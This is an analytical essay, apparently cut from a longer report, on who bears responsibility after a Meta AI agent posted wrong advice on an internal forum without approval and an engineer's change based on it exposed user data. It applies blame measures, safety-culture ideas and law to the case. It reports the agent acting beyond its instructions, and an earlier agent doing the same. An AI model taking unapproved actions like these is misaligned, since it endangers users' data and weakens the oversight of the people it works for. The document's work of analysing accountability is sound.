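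From late April, Meta also moved 30% to 50% of the engineers on core product teams to AI training data work, and infrastructure and security teams lost many people. This may have weakened Meta's safeguards later in the year, but the March exposure had ended more than a month before the moves began. Meta had an internal leaderboard of token use by mid-April, when Gergely wrote about it. The leaderboard may be older, but it would be relevant only if it was already running in early March.

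### Checks that could have stopped the exposure

Clayton did not say which "other checks" the engineer should have made. Several checks could have stopped the advice from leading to the exposure, but the engineer could have put few of them in place alone.

| Check | How it could have helped | Who normally provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The engineer tries the change on a copy of the system without real data, then tries to open protected records from an account that should be refused | The company builds the test system and the engineer uses it |
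| Second reviewer | Someone who knows the system reads the change before it takes effect | The company makes approval compulsory and a colleague gives it |
| Staged change | The change reaches a few machines or accounts first, which limits the exposure if it is wrong | The infrastructure team |
| Automatic block on wider access | Software compares who can open the data before and after the change, and stops it if the group grows | The security or privacy team |

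Of these checks, Clayton's remark best fits testing, which an engineer can decide to do without anyone's permission if there is somewhere safe to do it. Most tests confirm that something works for the people who need it, but this one would have had to confirm that it still didn't work for anyone else.

A second reviewer, especially one who owns the system, is less likely to have the same gaps in knowledge as the engineer, though the reviewer might also defer to the agent's explanation or approve the change in a hurry. Staging a change works well for catching faults that cause crashes or error messages, because they show up on the first few machines. But when data becomes readable to too many people, nothing breaks, so engineers may see no problems in the first stage and proceed.

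The automatic block would have been the most reliable of the four, because it works even if everyone involved believes the advice. But engineers often have good reasons to give colleagues access, and if software stopped every such change, they would soon learn to click through the warnings. Meta could limit the block to the tables of user data that its FTC order already covers.

It is not known which of these checks existed for the system involved in March. Meta's usual safeguards for code may not have applied, because the engineer may have changed a permission instead. Gergely credits Facebook with one of the industry's most sophisticated systems for releasing changes automatically, but also quotes a 2022 description of Meta as having surprisingly little automated testing and documentation compared with other large technology companies. If documentation was still sparse in 2026, an engineer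 who wanted to verify the agent's advice may have had little to compare it with.

Landymore reports that Amazon's leaders admitted at a meeting in March 2026 that changes made with AI's help were disrupting the company's main shopping business, and promised more oversight of how such changes go into effect. Their response put at least part of the burden on the company's procedures, whereas Clayton put it on one engineer.

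How fair Clayton's criticism is depends on what safeguards the engineer had available. If Meta had a test system and required a second person's approval, and the engineer knowingly bypassed them, the engineer deserves much of the blame, whoever wrote the advice. If a single employee could open user data to colleagues with one unreviewed change, the engineer was at most careless, and Meta had relied on that person's judgement to protect the data.

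## Tracing responsibility along the chain of events

Clayton was probably right that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer had done other checks. But it also would not have happened if the agent had not posted, if its advice had been correct, or if Meta's systems had blocked the change. So the remark doesn't show that the engineer bears more responsibility than anyone else.

### Causing an outcome, being to blame and being answerable

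Something causes an outcome if it makes a difference to whether it happens. A storm can cause a power cut without being to blame for it. People are to blame if they contributed to a bad outcome by acting worse than they should have. This normally requires that they could have foreseen and avoided the harm. People are answerable if they owe others an explanation and perhaps a remedy. A restaurant owner is answerable to a guest who falls ill from the food, even if a supplier was at fault and the owner could not have known.

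The agent at Meta helped cause the exposure, but demanding compensation from it would be pointless. Meta is answerable to the users whose data was exposed, whether or not any of its employees did something blameworthy. Clayton's sentence about the engineer is only about causes. It helps Meta only if readers think it assigns blame, and even then it doesn't make the engineer answerable to users instead of the company.

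### The but-for test at each link

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The table applies the test to four links in the reported chain.

| Link | What would have happened without it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's post | The engineer would have had no such advice to follow | Someone else might have given the same advice |
| The error in the post | Correct advice would presumably have exposed nothing | Meta has not published the advice |
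| The decision to follow it | The advice would have remained text on a forum | Another reader might have followed it |
| The absence of a block | Software or a second reviewer would have stopped the change | The block might have missed this kind of change |

All four links pass the test, given the reported facts. The missing approval, which made the incident newsworthy, is less clearly a cause than the error in the advice. If the agent had asked for permission to post, the engineer who ran it might have approved the draft without reading it, and the exposure would have followed anyway.

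The test also counts far too many things as causes, including the employee's question and Meta's decision to have a staff forum. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explained this problem to mock jurors using the example of a pensioner who loses benefits to identity theft. The theft would not have happened if the pensioner had died before retiring, but staying alive is not a fault. They told the jurors to count an act as a fault only if it also showed a lack of care and made that kind of harm reasonably foreseeable.

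By that standard, asking a technical question was not a fault. Following unverified advice about a change that could expose user data may well have been one. Letting an agent post unreviewed answers where engineers look for instructions may well have been a fault too, as may leaving user data one unreviewed change away from exposure, if the system worked that way. The extra conditions shorten the list of causes, but it still includes more than the engineer's actions.

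### Measuring degrees of responsibility

The but-for test breaks down when two causes are each sufficient. If two people had posted the same wrong advice and the engineer had relied on both, the exposure would have happened without either post, so neither would count as a cause. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that handles such cases. Roughly, they count something as a cause if the outcome would depend on it once some other facts were different, and they give it a lower score the more facts would have to differ:

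degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

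In the chain as reported, the exposure required the post, the error, the engineer's act and the absence of a block. Removing any one of them would have prevented it, so k is 0 and the score is 1 for each. Several factors can have the full score because the scores are not shares of a total. Clayton's remark implies a score of 1 for the engineer's act, which is correct, but the other three factors also score 1.

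The table shows what happens when a colleague enters the story.

| Situation | Agent's post | Colleague's post | Engineer's act | Absence of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain as reported | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| A colleague independently posts the same advice, and the engineer relies equally on both posts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| A colleague could have posted the same advice but does not | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |

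If a colleague had also posted the advice, the exposure would depend on the agent's post only once the colleague's was removed, so k is 1 and each post scores 1/2. The engineer's act still scores 1, because declining to follow the advice would have prevented the exposure however many people had given it. If a colleague could have posted the advice but didn't, the agent's post keeps its full score of 1, so Meta's argument that a human could have made the same error doesn't lower that score.

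Timing also affects the score. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's throw scores 0, although his rock would otherwise have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if the engineer had acted on the agent's post before seeing a colleague's, the colleague's post would score 0. The agent's post would score 1 if one allows the possibility that the colleague's post would have had no effect even without the agent's, and 1/2 if one rules that out as unrealistic.

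*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for looking only at the smallest set of changes. In its three-player example, the first and third players, or the second and third, are jointly responsible for an outcome. The measure gives all three 1/2, although the third belongs to both pairs. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which divides a total among players according to what each adds to every possible group. In the March chain, where any one of four changes would have prevented the exposure, a Shapley division gives each link a quarter. Nobody has reported a second post, but if a colleague had also posted the same advice, a division that leaves out the missing block would give the engineer's act two thirds and each post a sixth.

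The four links can be ranked by how unusual each was. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that includes what is normal, because people's judgements about causes depend on it. It was presumably abnormal at Meta for an agent to post without approval, whereas engineers probably followed forum advice every day. On that view, the agent's post is the more natural choice for "the cause". But if Meta's engineers routinely tested such advice first, the failure to test it was abnormal too.

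The measure is perhaps more useful for designing safeguards than for dividing blame. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a score of 1 is a weak point, because the outcome depends on it alone. If wrong advice appears on the forum and only an engineer's caution protects the data, that caution scores 1 for the data's safety. If a second reviewer and an automatic block would each also have stopped the change, all three safeguards score 1/3, and any two can fail without exposing the data. Clayton's remark that better checks by one person would have prevented the exposure may therefore describe a system with too few safeguards.

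### What each party had reason to expect

The scores above don't account for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for that, the *degree of blame*. They list the situations a party considered possible before acting, multiply the party's degree of responsibility in each by the probability the party gave it, and add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

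Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer at Meta thought following the advice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing data. The engineer's act would score 1 if data was exposed and 0 otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.001.

The engineer's blame may depend more on what they should have believed than on what they did believe. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 if judged by the doctor's actual beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. A careful engineer who knew that a bot had written the advice, and that the change affected user data, might have put the risk at 5%. The degree of blame would then be 0.05, or 50 times as high. Clayton's phrase "known better" implies such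 a standard, but Meta has not said what a careful engineer could have known.

Now consider a team that decides whether to block risky changes automatically. Suppose it expects engineers to follow 500 similar pieces of advice in a year, each with the original risk of one in 1,000. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is:

1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.39

If a block would have prevented all the exposures, the team's degree of blame for omitting it is 0.39. This figure covers any exposure during the year, while the engineer's covers a single decision, so the two do not measure blame for the same event. But the example shows how a risk that one engineer could reasonably overlook can be serious for the people who set the rules for everyone.

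Anyone who judges the engineer today knows the advice was wrong, which makes the decision to follow it look worse than it could have at the time. Chockler and Halpern's main definition avoids this by using beliefs held before the act. But they acknowledge that their measures leave out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral blame.

A theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues ties blame for unintentional harm to whether a party had both an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory with mock jurors. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally and one met more of these conditions, the jurors gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of 381 comparisons. The table applies the two conditions to the people involved in the March incident.

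| Party | Obligation to prevent the exposure | Capacity to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who ran the agent | Probably, as its user | Only if the tool let the engineer hold back or quickly remove the post |
| The engineer who followed the advice | Yes, if the change visibly affected access to user data | Depends on what tests and documentation were available |
| The team that built or configured the agent | Yes, if it let the agent write to a forum | Yes, by making the agent wait for approval, if the engineer would then have caught the error |
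| The team in charge of the exposed systems | Yes | Probably, by requiring a second person or an automatic check |

The two teams could have acted weeks earlier, without knowing what advice the agent would give, so the case against them depends less on what happened in the moment. That does not necessarily mean they deserve more blame than the engineer. They may have built safeguards that the engineer bypassed, or asked for time to build them and been overruled by managers.

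### Whether the agent created a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for certain harms caused by AI. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither can foresee. If responsibility requires control, nobody is responsible for some of what the machine does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes the gap as the idea that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous systems may no longer be responsible for the systems' actions.

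Critics reply that the technology alone cannot create such a gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that people decide who will answer for a system when they design and adopt it, and can refuse one for which nobody answers. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. Another objection is that people can control a risk without predicting each event, just as dog owners can keep a dog on a lead without knowing which passer-by it will try to bite.

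The objection about control is strong in the March case. Everyone who builds tools with language models knows that the models make mistakes, even if nobody could have predicted the exact mistake in the advice. An agent acting without asking was also foreseeable, because Summer Yue's agent had done so weeks earlier. An approval button would have let the engineer control the post without anyone having to predict what the agent would write.

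A narrower gap in responsibility is possible if everyone at Meta took reasonable care and the exposure was bad luck. Nobody would then be to blame, though Meta would still be answerable to its users. It is hard to believe that everyone took reasonable care at a company that let one engineer's action open user data to unauthorised colleagues, but the undisclosed details could make this more plausible.

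### The problem of many hands

The March incident may be an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in a 1980 article on public officials, called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that it is hard to identify anyone as morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, noting that large teams build software, often from parts that others wrote. She also warned against using the computer as a scapegoat, and the phrase "rogue agent" makes that easy to do.

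This fits the March incident much better than the responsibility gap does. Besides the two engineers, the people who contributed probably include those who gave the agent access to the forum, chose or trained its language model, or designed the permissions on the exposed systems, as well as anyone who knew about the "additional issues" and didn't fix them. Each could say, perhaps sincerely, that someone else should have caught the problem.

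Thompson argued for still judging individuals in such cases by what they contributed and what they knew, instead of blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Only Meta has the information to do that for the March incident. Outsiders know about the engineers' part but not who made the earlier decisions, so the engineers are easier to criticise. Meta could correct this by explaining which decisions made the exposure possible and which teams made them.

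### Whether the engineer was a moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame can shift to the operator by accident or by design.

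One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then opened, as intended, but jammed open and let water drain from the reactor. Backup pipes could not help because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

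The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe. Yet the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Clayton's remark about the engineer has the same form. Both statements may be true, but the commission could have said the same thing, just as truly, about the missing water gauge.

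The engineer who followed the agent's advice resembles the operators in some ways. The agent's post was misleading and could have appeared to have the approval of the engineer who ran the agent. In the published quotations, Clayton criticised the person closest to the exposure and mentioned no failure by the people who built the agent or the exposed systems.

But the operators at Three Mile Island had to act quickly, amid alarms and misleading instruments. As far as anyone has reported, the engineer faced no emergency and could have waited or asked someone else. Elish does not deny that the operators' actions made the accident worse, so the engineer could be a moral crumple zone and still deserve some blame. The term fits if the blame is out of proportion to the engineer's control, but outsiders do not know how much control the engineer had.

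Early headlines after Three Mile Island also blamed the operators, whereas most headlines in March 2026 blamed the agent. Meta has not named the engineer or reported any punishment. So Clayton's remark looks like an attempt, deliberate or not, to use the engineer as a crumple zone, but one that had little success in public. Nobody outside Meta knows whether it had more effect inside the company.

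### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Clayton's explanation may appeal to a common tendency in how people assign responsibility. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research finding that the 1/(k + 1) measure roughly matches people's judgments. But the measure treats humans and machines alike, which people often don't do.

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other responsible for correcting mistakes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how far each had caused the death. If only one had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both had made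 mistakes, participants in the first study, of 786 people, rated the human 16.9 points higher than the machine.

The machine's rating also depended on its partner. When it failed as the main driver, its rating was 57.2 if a human was supposed to correct it and 68.0 if another machine was, even though it behaved identically in both versions. The "machine" ratings combined answers about the car with answers about its manufacturer, so a human in the car apparently reduces the blame on the company as well.

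The March incident resembles the crashes in which both parties erred, since the agent gave wrong advice and the engineer failed to catch it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect people to be too lenient towards the agent and its maker. But the effect may be small. When Awad and colleagues presented the crashes as realistic newspaper articles, the difference was 10.7 points in a study of 375 people and only 2.6 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, which is the better guide to public opinion.

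Carro and Lagnado's experiments are closer to the March incident in one respect, because in some of them an AI system gives instructions to a person. The researchers asked British and American participants about a fictional theft from bank accounts. Participants blamed the person more than the AI, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. When the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did so, participants rated the person's blame at 86.5 out of 100 and the AI's at 57.2. When the roles were reversed, the ratings were 86.7 for the person and 47.4 for the AI.

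This did not hold when the AI chose the crime itself. When the user had only asked it to make money and it decided to hack bank accounts, participants in the first study gave the AI 78.4 and the user 45. The unapproved post at Meta is a little like this, since the engineer who ran the agent asked for an analysis and the agent went further. The exposure is more like the version in which a person carries out an AI's instructions. But the person there knowingly commits a crime, whereas the engineer who followed the agent's advice apparently made an honest mistake, so people would probably blame that engineer less.

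How people divide blame also depends on whose actions an account includes. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed the user less when the AI's developer had skipped security tests or ignored their results, especially if the user had made only a harmless request. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. Clayton's published remarks mention the agent and the engineer but no decision by the agent's developers. If the finding applies to Meta, an account that included the developers' decisions would make the engineer look less blameworthy.

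Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame that people place on the AI itself. Their 199 American mock jurors each read two of four fictional cases and divided the fault in each among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent deletes a neighbour's business data without asking. Of the participants who passed an attention check in both cases, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one. In the data-loss case, one participant assigned the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone, and assigned the company none.

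The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company. That figure overstates the tendency because it includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still shifted extra fault from the company to the user or the victim.

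So calling the agent "rogue" may harm Meta less than it seems. Readers who blame the agent must still decide which people or company should be held responsible for it, and some will choose the engineer. The comparison is imperfect because the users in the experiment were independent of the company, while both engineers worked for Meta. Mock jurors might have been more willing to hold the company responsible if the user had been one of its employees.

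## Who should answer for the incident: staff, company and law

Meta should answer to its users for the March exposure, whichever employee was at fault. Inside the company, the people who decided what the agent could post and what a single engineer could change probably have the most to explain. US law broadly supports making the company answer to outsiders, although no court has ruled on the March incident and users would have trouble bringing a case.

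### Five candidates inside Meta

Meta has not named anyone involved, so the table relies on the reported facts and on how large companies usually divide such work. One person may belong to more than one group.

| Candidate | Control over what happened | Likely knowledge beforehand | Power to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who ran the agent | Chose to use it, but may have had no chance to stop the post | That it could be wrong; perhaps not that it could post unasked | Little, beyond giving clearer instructions |
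| The employee who acted on the advice | Took the last step before the exposure | That a bot wrote the advice, according to Meta; perhaps not that nobody had reviewed it | Little, beyond checking more carefully |
| The team that built the agent | Decided whether it could post and whether it had to ask first | That agents sometimes exceed their instructions | High: can add an approval step for every user |
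| The owners of the access controls | Decided what one person could change alone | Which data was sensitive and who could reach it | High: can require a second person or an automatic check |
| The executives who approved the agent's use | Decided how widely and how quickly it spread | The general risks; perhaps not the weak points of any one system | Highest: can pay for safeguards or delay the tool |

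The two engineers were the most directly involved in the exposure but can do the least to prevent another, because any of their colleagues could still follow bad advice from the same agent. The team that built the agent and the owners of the access controls can each reduce that risk for everyone.

Executives are harder to judge. Nobody would expect them to know the permissions on a particular set of user data, and no executive may have formally approved the agent, since in-house tools often spread because engineers like them. But only executives can hold back a popular tool until its safeguards are ready, so it matters what their staff had told them. An executive who ignored a warning about unreviewed posts would bear more responsibility than anyone else in the table.

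### The case for holding individuals accountable

An engineer who can make user data visible to colleagues holds a position of trust. Meta pays its engineers well for their judgement, and the engineer making a change is often the only person who knows exactly what it is and when it will happen. Engineers have less reason to be careful if they can always say that the system should have stopped them. A user whose messages are exposed also has a fair complaint against an engineer who could have waited ten minutes and asked a colleague.

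Companies act only through people. If Meta alone is held responsible, its shareholders bear any fine, and the employees who made the decisions may lose nothing.

This argument applies to managers at least as much as to engineers. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each important part of their business. Regulators can penalise that manager personally if the bank breaks a rule in that area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule for AI agents would make a named manager responsible for each agent, so that manager could not later deny responsibility for it.

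### The case for holding the company accountable

Users gave their data to Meta. They did not choose either engineer and cannot find out who the engineers are. Meta also gains from the speed of its agents, so it would be unfair to let it shift the consequences of mistakes onto its staff or users.

Liability is also a better incentive for a company than for an engineer. In *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of an AI liability bill, California's Senate Rules Committee argues that companies facing negligence claims have a reason to invest in testing and monitoring. An engineer who fears dismissal can be more careful but can't order a new test system.

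The weakness of this position is that a company can accept responsibility in general terms without naming a decision it regrets or changing anything. Its acceptance means little unless it comes with an explanation and a repair that outsiders can check.

The two positions can be reconciled because they concern accountability to different audiences. Users should be able to turn to Meta without first finding out which employee was careless. Meta can then decide what each employee should answer for, using records that outsiders do not have.

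### Where blameless review still allows discipline

A blameless review looks for faults in systems and procedures and does not punish individuals for honest mistakes. This is mainly because reviewers need to know what people saw, believed and did, and employees who expect punishment will leave out the most useful parts. Reviewers therefore start by assuming that each action made sense to the person at the time, and try to find out why.

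"Just culture", an approach that grew up in aviation and medicine, is more explicit about the limits. EU aviation law (Regulation 376/2014) protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but the protection does not extend to gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A version by the safety engineer David Marx, which many hospitals use, sorts conduct into three kinds:

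- Human error is a slip or lapse. The organisation consoles the person and repairs the system.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person does not see or believes is justified. The organisation coaches the person and removes the reasons for taking the shortcut.
- Reckless behaviour is a conscious choice to ignore a serious and unjustifiable risk. The organisation may discipline the person.

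Reviewers often add a substitution test, asking whether another employee with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, replacing the employee would achieve little.

Based on the published facts, the engineer's decision to follow the agent's advice was most likely at-risk behaviour. Labels did little to change people's conduct in most experiments, so many colleagues would probably have done the same. If the engineer had knowingly skipped a compulsory review or ignored a specific warning about user data, the decision would look reckless instead.

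The same categories apply to managers, although companies less often apply them to managers. A manager who knew that the agent posted without approval but left it running because a fix would be inconvenient would be harder to excuse than an engineer who trusted one answer.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote a book on just culture, argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where they draw it. This is a difficulty at Meta because reviewers can be most lenient toward themselves, and the people who classify the engineer's conduct may report to the executives who promoted the agent.

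### Meta's remark about the engineer

Clayton's point about "other checks" could appear in a blameless review, since reviewers often find that a missing check would have prevented an incident. But they would start their inquiry there, asking whether the check existed, how long it took, whether anyone else used it, and why it seemed unnecessary that day.

Clayton's phrase "known better" suggests only that Meta should employ engineers who know more. A finding could admit the same omission and also identify what Meta should build. An invented example would be: "The engineer changed the permission without testing who else would gain access. The tool had no such test and did not require a second approval."

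Clayton's remark therefore fails the standard of a blameless review, but only mildly, because Clayton neither named the engineer nor called for punishment, and a reply to a journalist is not a review. Meta's internal review may have been entirely fair. Still, employees read the news, and an engineer who sees the company's spokesperson single out a colleague may hesitate before reporting the next mistake. That would be a serious problem for Meta, because its incident process depends on staff reporting problems early.

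### Employer liability

Under US law, employers have long been liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is called *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"). An engineer changing a work system to solve a work problem falls well within it.

This makes Clayton's remark a poor legal defence against a user. If a user sued Meta and Meta replied that its engineer had been careless, Meta would be helping to prove the user's case, because an employee's carelessness is what makes the employer liable. The user could in principle sue the engineer as well, but California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs, so Meta would probably still pay.

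The rule applies to employees, and an AI agent is not one. US courts generally treat a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A user who blamed the agent's post would therefore have to show that a person or the company was negligent, for example by letting the agent post advice that no one had reviewed.

Proving harm is the greater obstacle to suing. The credit agency TransUnion once marked thousands of people as possible matches for a list of terrorists and other criminals. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages in federal court over the false alerts, because TransUnion had not passed their files to anyone. People whose data was exposed at Meta for two hours, but whose data nobody looked up, would face the same objection. They would also have to learn that their data was involved, and only Meta can tell them.

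### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In a case about the March incident, Meta could not defend itself by saying that the agent had posted on its own. The engineer who ran the agent could not use that defense either, because the section covers people who use AI as well as companies that develop it. It is less clear whether someone who follows advice posted by a colleague's agent "uses" that agent.

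Under the section, a defendant may still bring evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies. These exceptions address an objection by the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The state senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify the point.

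Meta could argue that the exact error in the advice was unforeseeable, or that additional system issues would have exposed the data anyway. The second argument would not help much, because those systems were presumably Meta's too. Meta could also point to the engineer's share of the fault, but as the employer it would be liable for most of that share. If the agent ran on another company's model, blaming that company would work better.

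Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems the better description. The bill makes no one newly liable, and a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with the defence the bill prohibits.

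Meta has not blamed the incident on an autonomous machine. Its spokesperson, Clayton, played down the agent's part and emphasised the engineer's. AB 316 governs what defendants argue in court, so it does not affect what a spokesperson tells a newspaper.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI's advice came from British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

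In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

Two of Air Canada's arguments resemble arguments about the March incident. The airline said it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also said Moffatt could have found the right policy through a link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

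In the Air Canada case, the tribunal wrote that the airline was suggesting "in effect" that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and noted that Air Canada had not explained its reasoning. The most famous example of a company blaming its AI is therefore partly the adjudicator's inference, but many accounts report that Air Canada used those words itself. The Senate Rules Committee reprinted a news article that made this claim when it explained why California needed AB 316.

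The ruling gives some support to the view that Meta can't treat its agent as separate from itself, but much less to the view that the engineer had no duty to check. Moffatt was a customer using an airline's public website, whereas the engineer was a professional who read a reply with a disclaimer on an internal forum before making a change that could affect other people's data. A tribunal could easily accept that Moffatt was reasonable to trust the airline about its own fares and still find it unreasonable for the engineer to trust a bot about access to user data.

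The decision also carries little legal weight outside its own dispute, because it came from a small-claims body whose rulings do not bind courts in Canada or California. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline did not supply the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company might have made a stronger case.

### Whether AI incident-reporting laws cover the exposure

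California's SB 53, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of very large AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is normally 15 days after discovery. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it recognises these kinds of incident:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or injury results;
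- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require Meta to report the March exposure to California, and would not have done so even if similar incidents had happened every week. Nobody was physically hurt, and no report suggests that the agent deceived anyone. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

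New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours, but had not taken effect in March. The EU's AI Act is a closer fit, because its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. Since August 2025 the act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Whether that requirement covered the March exposure depends on which model the agent used, who provided it, and whether the exposure broke data protection law.

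These laws mainly cover disasters, and whether data breach laws apply depends on what happened to personal data. An agent can act without approval and contribute to a two-hour internal exposure without triggering either kind of law.

### What guidance on agents asks of companies

Guidance for companies that use agents covers much more of what went wrong in March. Singapore published a framework for such companies on 22 January 2026, about seven weeks before the incident. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes it as the first in the world to guide businesses comprehensively on agents. The framework is voluntary, and CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. It did not bind Meta's offices in California,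 but it shows what a careful company could have known to do by March.

According to JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026), organisations should allocate responsibilities clearly and set points at which a person must approve the agent's actions. Before they start, they should consider how sensitive the data is, which systems the agent connects to, and how one error could set off others. At Meta, that exercise might have revealed that the agent could endanger user data without having access to it, just by writing where people with access would read.

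The framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department that answers for it, and recording what it does. Meta's footer met part of this recommendation because it labelled the reply as written by a bot. It is not known whether the post appeared under the name of the engineer who ran the agent, which would have made it look more like a colleague's considered advice. A good log would show what the engineer asked for and whether the agent had been told not to post, which would largely settle how much the engineer has to answer for.

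The framework gives users responsibilities too, which could lend Clayton some support, but it also calls for the company to prepare users. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists training in how to oversee agents, information about what an agent can do, and a contact for reporting malfunctions. An engineer who had all of these and ignored them would be more at fault than one who had only a footer.

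In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gives narrower advice to outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities. It asks them to spell out in every prompt what the model may and may not do, and to phrase limits as instructions instead of descriptions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the description may turn out to be false. The same advice could help on a staff forum, where an engineer would write "do not post this" instead of describing the situation with "this is just for me".

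### Meta's statement about the August test

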